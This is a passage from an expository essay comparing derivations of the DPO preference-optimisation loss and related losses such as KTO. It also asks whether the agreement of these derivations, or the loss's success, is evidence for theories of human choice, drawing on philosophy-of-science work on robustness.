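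Their main derivation has no reference model. The policy maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times its entropy, a measure of randomness, so $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$. Substituting this into the formula gives their Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) loss, which is written in terms of the policy's own log-probabilities. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, which fixes the level of the advantages, so no unknown constant has to cancel. Given unlimited comparisons of this kind and a flexible enough policy, minimising the CPL loss recovers the optimal policy.

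But the CPL loss differs from the DPO loss. If the reference model makes the preferred response ten times as probable as the rejected one, the DPO margin is 0 at the start of training, while the CPL margin, with $\alpha=0.1$ and no discounting, is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23.

Hejna and colleagues give two ways to get from regret to DPO. The simpler one treats a response as a single step. No later state follows, so the advantage is the reward minus the value of the prompt, and that value cancels between the two responses:

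$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)-V^*(x)]-[r(x,y_l)-V^*(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the rest of the argument is the same as in the original derivation. The regret premise adds nothing in the one-step case, because it makes the same predictions as the reward premise.

The other way keeps several steps and measures regret against the best policy under a KL penalty. Each advantage is then $\beta$ times a log-ratio, and substituting this gives a multi-step version of DPO, again with no constant that has to cancel. If the steps are tokens and $\gamma=1$, the log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response, and the result is the DPO loss.

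Hejna and colleagues believe nobody had considered this premise before, and suggest that it might suit people who see only a fixed set of behaviours. It looks odd for people judging text, because it includes the reference model and $\beta$ in the account of how they choose. Both are part of the developer's training set-up, and labellers know neither. In the original derivation, they belong to the developer's goal instead.

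But the oddity has no effect on comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt. Without discounting, the advantages of a response add up to its total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, by the same telescoping sum as before. Subtracting one response's total from another's cancels $V^*(s_0)$ and leaves the difference in reward, which doesn't depend on the reference model or $\beta$. The regret and reward accounts therefore predict the same choices, so no amount of standard preference data can distinguish them.

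The reward and regret accounts make different predictions about unfinished responses. In the two-token example, suppose a labeller sees only the first token, A or B. Neither token has earned any reward, so the reward account predicts an even split. The advantages of A and B are log 1.6 and log 0.4, a difference of log 4, so the regret account predicts that labellers choose A 80% of the time.

### Learning rewards as classification

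The next approach measures only how well a score predicts which response people chose. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) labels each pair of responses +1 if the first won and −1 if the second did. The ideal classifier makes the fewest errors, but their number is hard to minimise directly. The standard remedy in machine learning is to minimise a smooth or convex function $f$ in its place.

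A classifier could use any function of the two responses. Tang and colleagues use the difference between two single-response scores because RLHF maximises a reward and so needs one number per response. They do not base this choice on the Bradley–Terry model. They then replace the difference in rewards with $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios, as in the original derivation. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$ for margin $m$, gives SLiC. The theory requires only that the loss function $f$ is convex and is decreasing at zero, so DPO is just one of the losses it allows.

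This argument makes no assumption about the structure of preferences, but the classifier can learn nothing from some kinds of preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, and the data contain equally many comparisons of each kind. For any convex $f$ that is decreasing at zero, the best achievable scores for A, B and C are equal. The classifier then predicts an even split for every pair, and the best policy is the reference model. Tang and colleagues accept that maximising a reward is an imperfect goal when people's preferences have no consistent order.

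### Two sources of responses

A different assumption about the data makes the logistic function a result instead of a choice. Suppose that, for each prompt, preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected responses come independently from another distribution, $\pi_l$. Shuffle the two responses in a pair and ask which one came from $\pi_w$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y_1\text{ came from }\pi_w) = \frac{\pi_w(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)}{\pi_w(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)+\pi_w(y_2)\,\pi_l(y_1)} = \sigma\big(u(y_1)-u(y_2)\big),\qquad u(y)=\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}.$$

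Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives the logistic form. The score $u(y)$ is positive when a response is more common among preferred responses than rejected ones, and negative when it is less common.

To turn this classifier into a policy, let the developer maximise the average of $u$ minus the usual KL penalty. The closed form from the original derivation applies with $u$ in place of the reward:

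$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_u(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Solving for the score gives $u(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))+\beta\log Z_u(x)$. The constant $\beta\log Z_u(x)$ cancels between the two responses, and maximum likelihood again gives the DPO loss.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work in the other direction. They start with the DPO loss, set its derivative with respect to the policy to zero, and find that the policy above minimises the loss. They then show that it also solves the penalised problem with $u$ as the reward. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi^*=\pi_w$, and the trained model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses. At $\beta=0.1$, a response twice as common among the preferred as among the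 rejected gets $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times its reference weight before normalisation, compared with 2 times at $\beta=1$.

Pan and colleagues correctly stress that the result doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption, but their independence assumption implies the Bradley–Terry formula, with $u$ as the reward. The derivation therefore replaces an assumption about people with one about data collection.

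Preferred and rejected responses are plausibly independent when they come from separate sources, for instance when a strong model writes every preferred response and a weak model writes every rejected one. The label then identifies the source of a response, and no human chooses between responses. In ordinary preference data, a labeller picks one of two responses, so the winner and the loser depend on each other.

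The error from assuming independence can be large. Suppose every pair contains responses A and B, and people prefer A 80% of the time. A then makes up 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones, which gives $u(A)=\log 4$ and $u(B)=-\log 4$. The formula predicts a margin of $2\log 4$, twice the margin at which the DPO loss is lowest. At $\beta=0.1$, the predicted policy multiplies the relative odds of A by about a trillion instead of a million. Two responses always satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula, so the error comes entirely from the independence assumption. Pan and colleagues adopt this assumption for simplicity and say that their formula matches the usual optimum "in certain cases".

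Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, avoid independent draws by working with the preference odds of each pair. They show that the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{p(y_w\succ y_l|x)}{p(y_l\succ y_w|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The equation contains no reward model or normalising constant, but it still depends on the Bradley–Terry model, as the cycle of A, B and C shows. The policy ratios always multiply to 1 around the cycle, and so do the reference ratios. The preference odds are 2 in each comparison and multiply to 8, so no policy can satisfy all three equations.

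Matching these ratios doesn't determine the loss either. Kim and colleagues derive a family of losses with the same minimiser that includes DPO's. Another member is $e^{-m}-m$, where $m$ is the margin. When 80% of people agree, its average over the labels is lowest at $m = \log 4$, as DPO's is. DPO follows only if the developer also decides to maximise the likelihood of the labels.

### Shared and differing premises

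The table compares the four derivations. The regret column refers to the one-step version, and the classification column to independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$.

| | Reward | Token-level | Regret | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action is | a whole response | one token | a whole response | a whole response |
| Premise about the labels | Bradley–Terry choices based on reward | Bradley–Terry choices based on summed token rewards | logistic choices based on advantage | independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ |
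| Developer's goal | reward minus KL penalty | summed token rewards minus KL penalty | reward minus KL penalty | average of $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ minus KL penalty |
| $\beta$ times the log-ratio represents | reward, up to a constant | each token's advantage | the response's advantage | $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, up to a constant |
| Constant that cancels | $\beta\log Z(x)$, between the two rewards | $V^*(s_0)$, after the sum telescopes | $V^*(x)$, between the two advantages | $\beta\log Z_u(x)$, between the two scores |
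| Source of the logistic function | assumption about choice | assumption about choice | assumption about choice | Bayes' rule |

All four derivations use maximum likelihood and a logistic function of the difference between two log-ratios. The three alternatives also share most of the original's less obvious assumptions, including that the data cover the responses.

Hejna and colleagues give a simple example of poor coverage. There are three possible actions, but the data compare only the first two, and people choose each equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then has the same CPL loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The two policies also have the same DPO loss if the reference model gives all three actions equal probability. None of the four readings of the log-ratio removes this ambiguity, because the data contain no information about the third action.

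A common prompt matters in every column of the table because, without one, a term such as $\beta\log Z(x_1)-\beta\log Z(x_2)$ would remain. Only the multi-step regret version can do without one, since its premise already subtracts the value of each state. But that version needs the stronger claim that people judge regret relative to the developer's own reference model.

Only some of the routes need the other premises. The token-level derivation requires rewards to be summed without discounting, because a discount factor below 1 would give later tokens less weight, and the token log-ratios would no longer sum to the log-ratio of the whole response. The multi-step regret version requires this too. Only the classification route needs independent draws, and it is also the only one that doesn't assume labellers have a reward in mind.

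In all four derivations, the log-ratio comes from the KL penalty. Changing what the labels mean changes how we interpret the log-ratio but not its form, whereas changing the penalty changes the loss. Kim and colleagues list a variant, f-DPO, that allows other measures of distance from the reference model and replaces the logarithm in the loss with another function of the probability ratio.

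## Whether a loss that works supports the model of human choice behind it

Most derivations of preference losses start from a claim about people, for instance that their choices follow differences in reward or in regret. If the loss trains good models, that success can look like evidence for the claim. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive a loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses, and conclude that successful losses work partly because they "reflect human biases in decision-making". In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) report strong benchmark results for RePO, a loss derived from regret, and conclude that regret is "a faithful abstraction of human feedback".

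### The inference

The argument runs as follows:

1. If people choose as the theory describes, minimising the loss produces a model that gives good answers.
2. Models trained with the loss do give good answers.
3. The theory is therefore probably right.

A loss that works doesn't prove that the model of human choice behind it is true, because the loss might work for some other reason. A successful prediction can still make a theory more probable, but only to the extent that the success would have been less likely if the theory were false.

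Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people choose by reward, a 25% chance that they choose by regret and a 25% chance that they do neither. Both theories lead to the DPO loss, so its success is equally likely under either, say 80%, compared with 40% if neither is true. If the loss succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability of reward to 57% and of regret to 29%, and lowers the probability of neither to 14%. Reward is still twice as probable as regret. If the loss were just as likely to work with neither theory true, its success would leave all three probabilities unchanged.

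The first step also relies on the derivation's other premises, such as a flexible model and varied data. A loss can therefore fail even if its theory of choice is right.

The evidence for RePO shows how little benchmark results can reveal about people. Kim, Cho and colleagues trained on two sets of preference pairs. One was synthetic, with responses from four language models. The other consisted of solutions to mathematics problems, with correct ones labelled as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected. Those mathematics labels depended on correctness rather than anyone's regret, so good results with them can't show that people judge by regret.

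The same experiments included KTO, the loss derived from prospect theory. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, RePO did better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to general instructions, but KTO scored higher on Arena-Hard, a similar test, by 63.9% to 60.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 90.8% and RePO 90.6%. If these scores supported the theory behind each loss, they would support two different accounts of human judgement about equally.

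### Proper losses and a wider class of choice models

Zhou and colleagues show that a very wide range of losses is compatible with many theories of choice. Their argument uses proper losses, under which a forecaster can't lower their expected loss by announcing anything other than the true probability. The log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is proper. If the true chance of an event is 0.8, the expected log loss is 0.50 for announcing 0.8, 0.59 for announcing 0.6, and 0.64 for announcing 0.95. Absolute error is not proper, because the best announcement in this case would be 1.

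Zhou and colleagues generalise three parts of DPO.

They replace the KL divergence in the penalty with any Bregman divergence, which measures how much worse a forecaster does under some proper loss by announcing one distribution when another is true. The KL divergence is the case where that loss is the log loss. They require the loss to be proper because training may happen in rounds, and the policy from one round should be the best starting point for the next. The unknown constant for each prompt still cancels between the two responses.

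**The choice model.** They replace the Bradley–Terry model with a class of models that lets people abstain. It rests on several axioms. People never abstain between two copies of the same option. If they never abstain between A and B or between A and C, and A beats both or loses to both, they never abstain between B and C either. Whenever people prefer one option to another, a chain of preferences without abstentions connects the two. Strengths of preference must also combine consistently. The options include lotteries, which pick one of two responses at random. From these axioms, Zhou and colleagues derive

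$$p(y\succ y'|x)=F\big(u(x,y)-u(x,y')\big),\qquad F(z)+F(-z)\le 1,$$

where $u$ is a score for each response and $F$ is a strictly increasing function. If $F$ gives one response a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.3, the labeller abstains 10% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, $F$ is the logistic function and nobody abstains.

The final loss replaces DPO's logistic loss with $\psi(-m)$, where $\psi$ is any strictly increasing function and $m$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss falls as $m$ rises but need not be convex.

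Their main theorem is that every such $\psi$ is compatible with every such $F$, because a strictly proper loss always exists that connects them. The proof shows how to build it. A loss for a yes-or-no event has two halves: $\ell_1(q)$ is the cost of forecasting probability $q$ when the event happens, and $\ell_0(q)$ is the cost when it doesn't. When there are no abstentions, the construction is

$$\ell_0(q)=\psi\big(F^{-1}(q)\big),\qquad \ell_1'(q)=-\frac{1-q}{q}\,\ell_0'(q).$$

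The second equation ensures that the expected loss is lowest at the honest forecast. For the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ and the logistic choice model, it gives $\ell_0(q)=q/(1-q)$ and $\ell_1(q)=\log\big((1-q)/q\big)$. A developer can therefore use the exponential loss whether they accept Bradley–Terry or any other model in the class. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers can ignore human choice when they design a loss. By the same reasoning, a loss that works does not show which $F$ describes people.

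This compatibility is weaker than it sounds, because the data list the winner first in every pair and training therefore uses only $\ell_0$. In the earlier example, where 80% of people prefer one response, the average exponential loss is lowest at $m=\log 2$. The logistic function converts this to a choice probability of 0.67 instead of 0.8. A choice function twice as steep, $\sigma(2z)$, gives the correct 0.8, because $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are mirror images in its proper loss, so training with one is the same as training with both. The exponential loss is compatible with both choice functions in Zhou and colleagues' sense, but it recovers the true probabilities only with the steeper one.

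An error in the choice function is less likely to distort a model's ranking of answers than its predicted probabilities. For any strictly increasing $\psi$, the average loss for a pair is lower when the majority's choice has the higher score than when the scores are swapped. A test of whether the model gives popular answers may therefore miss an error that a test of its predicted probabilities would reveal.

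Compatibility is also weak evidence of performance. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with three non-convex losses and compared each with the exponential loss. Another language model judged the comparisons, and the new losses won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of them, averaged over two runs. The theory allows all of these losses and did not predict which would do best.

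### What the theorem excludes

The theorem covers common additions to DPO, such as a fixed target margin and a correction for response length. It allows for abstention but still requires every response to have a single score, so "any choice model" does not include models of cyclic preferences.

The theorem also excludes losses that fall and then rise again, such as cDPO's loss and IPO's squared loss, which penalises margins above its target. Zhou and colleagues' version of the squared loss stays at zero above the target.

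Changing the KL penalty creates another difficulty. The log loss for a response depends only on that response's probability, which is convenient when there are too many responses to list. Zhou and colleagues prove that with three or more possible responses, the log loss is the only proper loss with this feature, apart from rescaling and adding a constant.

With two possible responses, the squared loss $(1-q_i)^2$ is proper, meaning that an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. But with three responses whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03. A developer who replaces the logarithm with another function of a response's own probability may therefore end up with a loss that isn't proper.

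Zhou and colleagues work around this by treating each response as a separate yes-or-no event and adding up the proper losses. With the log loss, this gives the log-odds, $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, which the variant ORPO uses. Some variants still fall outside the framework, including f-DPO and one based on the chi-squared divergence, even though that divergence can be very close to KL.

### The psychology in KTO

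Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based prospect theory on experiments with monetary gambles. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point $z_0$, and that losses matter more. Their value function is

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z\ge z_0,\\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z<z_0.\end{cases}$$

The two numbers are medians across their subjects. A \$100 gain has a value of about 58, and a \$100 loss has a value of about −129. The exponent makes each extra dollar matter less, and the factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion.

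KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single responses that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ as the outcome and replace the power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h_\theta(y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}.\end{cases}$$

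Training maximises the average of $v$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ take the place of the loss-aversion factor.

KTO sets the reference point to the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, assuming that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too. That argument would apply to almost any biased estimate, so it does little to support this one.

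KTO's default settings omit loss aversion by setting the weights for desirable and undesirable responses both to 1. After allowing for unequal numbers of each, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable responses 1 to 1.5 times as much total weight as undesirable ones, whereas prospect theory would suggest giving undesirable responses more. The comparison is imperfect, because KTO's weights depend on a response's label and not on whether it is currently above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect heavier weights on undesirable responses to help with some tasks, such as preventing toxic output.

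The parts of the loss were tested by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with one part changed at a time. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Version | What changes | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | nothing | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| $z_0=0$ | no moving reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| $\log\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$ | a different curve, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
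| Identity instead of $\sigma$ | no curvature | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| $\lambda_D=0.5$ | undesirable responses count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| $\lambda_D=2$ | desirable responses count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The version closest to human loss aversion, in which undesirable responses count double, did much worse than the default on both tests. It scored slightly higher on HumanEval, a coding test (32.2 against 30.9). The reference point helped on GSM8K and BBH but made almost no difference on HumanEval or MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

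The shape of the curve mattered most, which is the best evidence for the psychological account, but Ethayarajh and colleagues also explain it without psychology. The slope of $\sigma$ is almost zero at both ends, so examples that are very easy or very hard for the model barely affect KTO training, and many of the hard ones may have wrong labels. For a desirable response with $\beta(h_\theta-z_0)=-5$, the slope of $\sigma$ is 0.007, whereas the slope of $\log\sigma$ is 0.99 and the slope of the identity function is constant. Resistance to bad labels would help even if the way people judge text were completely different from what the psychological account assumes.

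Preference comparisons alone can't show whether labellers have the values that prospect theory describes, either. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions can predict the same choices but imply different values. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, with a fixed reference point of 0 and $\beta=1$. Their values under $\sigma$ are 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 2 to both rewards raises the values to 0.95 and 0.88, but the Bradley–Terry choice probability stays at 0.73. They suggest that this result could help explain why KTO's advantage over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. In the human evaluation, KTO's answers beat the dataset's own answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO's.

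Ethayarajh and colleagues also make a wider argument, for which they define a family of "human-aware losses" that includes DPO and a version of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In their tests, members of the family matched or beat two other methods at every model size, though the differences were significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. But the definition doesn't require loss aversion. It excludes the two other methods for a reason unrelated to psychology, which is that their losses vary with the model even when it is identical to the reference model.

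They are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they write that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and that calling a loss "human-aware" does not mean it fully captures human behaviour.

### Testing choice models on people

A more direct test is how well a theory predicts people's choices when the experimenters already know the rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this test in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using a simple game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep lost \$50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The researchers taught people these rewards, then collected their preferences between pairs of short routes. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812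 preferences from 50 people.

Both theories used the true rewards and a logistic function with a fitted scale. On held-out choices, the average log loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore gave the recorded choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, but it still left most of the variation unexplained.

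Knox and colleagues also compared pairs of routes with the same difference in summed reward. People tended to prefer the route that improved the van's prospects more. Summed reward ignores those prospects, so this result is evidence against it as a model of human choice, whatever loss a developer uses.

The researchers then used the preferences to train policies. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with small datasets, but both models always did with about 180 or more preferences. The model that predicted people's preferences less well could therefore still produce a successful policy, so success alone would have been poor evidence for it.

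These results don't carry over directly to language models, because regret and summed reward predict the same choices between complete responses to one prompt.

How people choose also depends on how researchers ask them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and tried to make people follow either regret or summed reward. Showing people the relevant number for each route, or training them to calculate it, made their choices fit the intended theory better. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

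When people learned a method in one game and then judged routes in another, training in summed reward still worked but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game tired people out, and those participants did report more difficulty concentrating.

Learning did not necessarily improve when people's choices fit the theory better. In the single-game experiment, people trained to use summed reward followed that theory more closely than untrained people did. But when the researchers learned rewards from those choices using the same theory, the resulting policies performed comparatively poorly.

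## Whether agreement among derivations is evidence

The success of a loss is weak evidence for the theory of choice behind it. One can also infer in the other direction, from the theories to the loss. Derivations based on reward, token-level reinforcement learning, regret and classification all lead to the DPO loss, and this agreement looks like a reason to trust the loss. Philosophers of science have debated such inferences since the 1960s, mostly in connection with models in biology, economics and climate science. They call a result derivationally robust if it follows from several different sets of assumptions.

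### The argument from robustness

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins recommended studying one problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

The usual example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. With $V$ prey and $P$ predators, the numbers change over time as follows:

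$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, $a$ the rate of attack, and $b$ the rate at which eaten prey become new predators. Both populations hold steady when $V = m/(ab)$ and $P = r/a$. With $r=1$, $m=0.5$, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.5$, there are 10 prey and 10 predators. If a poison harms both species, lowering $r$ to 0.8 and raising $m$ to 0.7, the steady state moves to 14 prey and 8 predators, so the poison increases the number of prey.

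The model makes some assumptions that are false of real animals, such as that prey can never hide and predators never get full. Modellers have replaced several of these assumptions and found the same effect, even in simulations that follow individual animals. In all of these models, more prey means more predators, and more predators means fewer prey. According to the Volterra principle, a general poison helps the prey in any system of this kind, other things being equal.

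Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni developed Levins's remark into an explicit argument in 2010, using models from economics. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, reconstructs it in detail. In outline, it runs:

1. Each model combines a core, which describes the mechanism of interest, with tractability assumptions, which are false but make the mathematics manageable.
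2. The models share the core but differ in their tractability assumptions.
3. Every model leads to the same result.
4. If one tractability assumption produces an error in the result, that is no reason to expect another to produce the same error.
5. Each new derivation should therefore make modellers more confident that the result depends on the core.

The fourth step is the independence condition. Harris points out that the conclusion could mean either that all models of a certain kind yield the result or that the core mechanism produces it in the real world. Showing the first does not establish the second.

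### What the DPO derivations could support

The four DPO derivations share a core that includes the KL penalty, the logistic function and maximum likelihood. They differ over what counts as an action and what the labels reflect. Their agreement might be evidence that the loss trains better models than the usual alternatives do, that the premises are true, or that the form of the loss depends only on the shared premises.

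Kuorikoski and colleagues' argument is about which assumptions a result depends on. It does not directly support the core assumptions, because modellers put them into every model, and the result would follow from them whether or not they were true. Agreement also cannot show that all the differing premises are true when some contradict each other. For instance, the reward and regret accounts predict different choices between unfinished responses. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) likewise treats robustness as a way to identify claims such as the Volterra principle, which other evidence must then confirm.

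It is also hard to infer from agreement that the loss is good. The Volterra result describes what happens to animals, whereas a DPO derivation ends with a formula and a claim that minimising it achieves some goal. All four derivations reach the same formula, but they do not all agree on what minimising it achieves. In the classification derivation, for example, the average of $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ replaces reward in the goal.

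### The independence condition

If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong in the same way. Harris accepts this reasoning for scales because a person's weight causes the readings. But a poison's effect on real prey does not cause a set of equations to imply that effect. If several models with false assumptions agree, their agreement is just as puzzling when the result is true as when it is false.

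Kuorikoski and colleagues' condition concerns probabilities. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ mean that the first and second models yield the result, and let $R_T$ mean that the result holds in the real system. The condition requires

$$P(R_1 \,\&\, R_2 \mid R_T) = P(R_1\mid R_T)\,P(R_2\mid R_T).$$

Harris adds that the argument needs the same equation to hold when the result is false. She objects that models with a common core cannot meet this condition, because success with one makes success with the other more likely. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 50% chance that the core guarantees the result, and that otherwise each model yields it with probability 0.2, independently of the other. The chance that the second model yields the result is then 0.6 before any derivation and 0.87 after the first model succeeds.

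Harris also considers a weaker condition, under which the models need to be independent only once we know whether the core produces the result in the real world. This is more plausible, but most models share some tractability assumptions as well as a core, so success with one is still some reason to expect success with the next. Dependence can also be negative. For example, if at most one of two formulas for how fast predators eat can be adequate, success with one is a reason to doubt the other.

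Even if the derivations' errors were independent, their agreement would not be enough if those errors had a common direction. Kuorikoski and colleagues rely on a theorem by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that assumes unreliable measuring instruments give random readings, but instruments with the same bias would also agree with one another.

The DPO derivations are far from independent. They share most of their premises, and Rafailov and Hejna worked on both the token-level and the regret derivations. The researchers behind the later derivations also knew DPO's formula.

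### Three derivations of one loss

An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose someone gives a loss a 0.2 chance of being good, and expects theorists to find a derivation from a given starting point with probability 0.9 if the loss is good and 0.6 if it is not. Finding one derivation multiplies the odds that the loss is good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

A prior probability of 0.2 that the loss is good gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If each independent derivation multiplies the odds by 1.5, three of them raise the odds to $0.25\times1.5^3 = 0.84$, which is a probability of 0.46. If finding one derivation guarantees the others, only the first counts as evidence, and it raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 0.27. If theorists would find a derivation for any loss, good or bad, the probability stays at 0.2.

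Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that after finding one derivation, theorists find each further one with probability 0.95 if the loss is good and 0.9 if it is not. The second and third derivations then each multiply the odds that the loss is good by only about 1.06.

| Relation between the derivations | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the loss is good |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.38 | 0.46 |
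| The first makes the others very likely | 1.67 | 0.29 |
| They stand or fall together | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| Theorists would find them for any loss | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At this rate, it would take nine derivations to raise the probability above 0.9, even if they were independent. A failed search shifts the odds more than a successful one, because it has probability 0.1 if the loss is good and 0.4 if it is not, which divides the odds by four. Three independent successes and one failure leave the probability at 0.17, lower than it was at the start. Readers who see three published derivations and no record of failed attempts may therefore overestimate the support for the loss.

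The factor of 1.5 also needs a reason. Perhaps good losses become popular and popular losses attract theorists, but then someone who already knows how popular the loss is learns nothing more from the derivation. Perhaps bad losses are hard to justify, but Zhou and colleagues' theorem is evidence against this, since it connects every strictly increasing loss function in their framework to every choice model in a wide class. If theorists can justify most losses, the factor is close to 1.

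### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that agreeing results should be judged by whether each one rules out an explanation that the earlier ones left open, not by whether they are independent. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and wondered whether their unusual shape was the cause. He tried pollen from other plants, and it also jiggled, which ruled out the shape. He then tried inorganic powders, and they jiggled too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were alike in most respects and far from independent, but each eliminated a possible explanation.

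On Schupbach's account, a new way of detecting a result is useful if success is nearly certain under the favoured hypothesis $H$ and nearly impossible under a remaining rival $H'$. Suppose that after the earlier experiments $H$ and $H'$ each have probability 0.4, and all other explanations together have 0.2. The new experiment succeeds and eliminates $H'$. If success was also certain under the other explanations, the probability of $H$ rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If success had probability 0.5 under them, the probability of $H$ rises to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

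Schupbach applies the same reasoning to models. Someone might suspect that poison helps the prey in the Lotka–Volterra model only because the prey cannot hide. A model in which prey can hide rules out that explanation if it gives the same result, even if the two models are otherwise identical.

Rafailov and colleagues' token-level derivation shows that the DPO loss follows when each token is treated as an action, provided the rewards are summed without discounting. The loss therefore doesn't depend on treating a whole response as a single action.

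Going from there to a claim about the world is harder, as Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined*. The motion of molecules explains why Brown saw the grains jiggle, but a poison's real effect does not explain why a model predicts that effect. A suitable hypothesis would have to be that the effect is real and that all the models can detect it, and not by luck.

Harris argues that models with incompatible assumptions cannot satisfy Schupbach's conditions for this hypothesis. If the incompatibility matters, at most one of the models can be adequate, so the hypothesis is false. If it does not matter, everyone already expected the models to agree, so there is no rival hypothesis to eliminate. Harris thinks the conditions still fail when we are unsure which case applies. This is doubtful because someone who is unsure can give some probability both to the hypothesis and to a rival that predicts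 disagreement.

Her argument allows agreement between incompatible models to count as evidence. She imagines a detective questioning people in Room A, where at most one person saw a murder and the others can only guess or lie. Their agreement can't be explained by all of them being truthful witnesses, but it is still evidence if the detective knows that one of them saw the murder. Suppose there are five equally likely suspects and three people in the room, exactly one of whom is a truthful witness while the other two guess at random. If the first person names a suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 0.2 to 0.47. It rises to 0.73 if the second person names the same suspect, and to 1 if the third does too.

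In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. The detective may learn something from the first answer but nothing more from the others.

### Learning a logical truth

Brian McLoone, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more basic objection in 2025, which Lehtinen describes and disputes in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026). A valid derivation shows that certain premises entail a result, and this entailment is a logical truth $T$. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so learning it cannot change the probability of any hypothesis:

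$$P(H\mid T) = \frac{P(H\,\&\,T)}{P(T)} = P(H).$$

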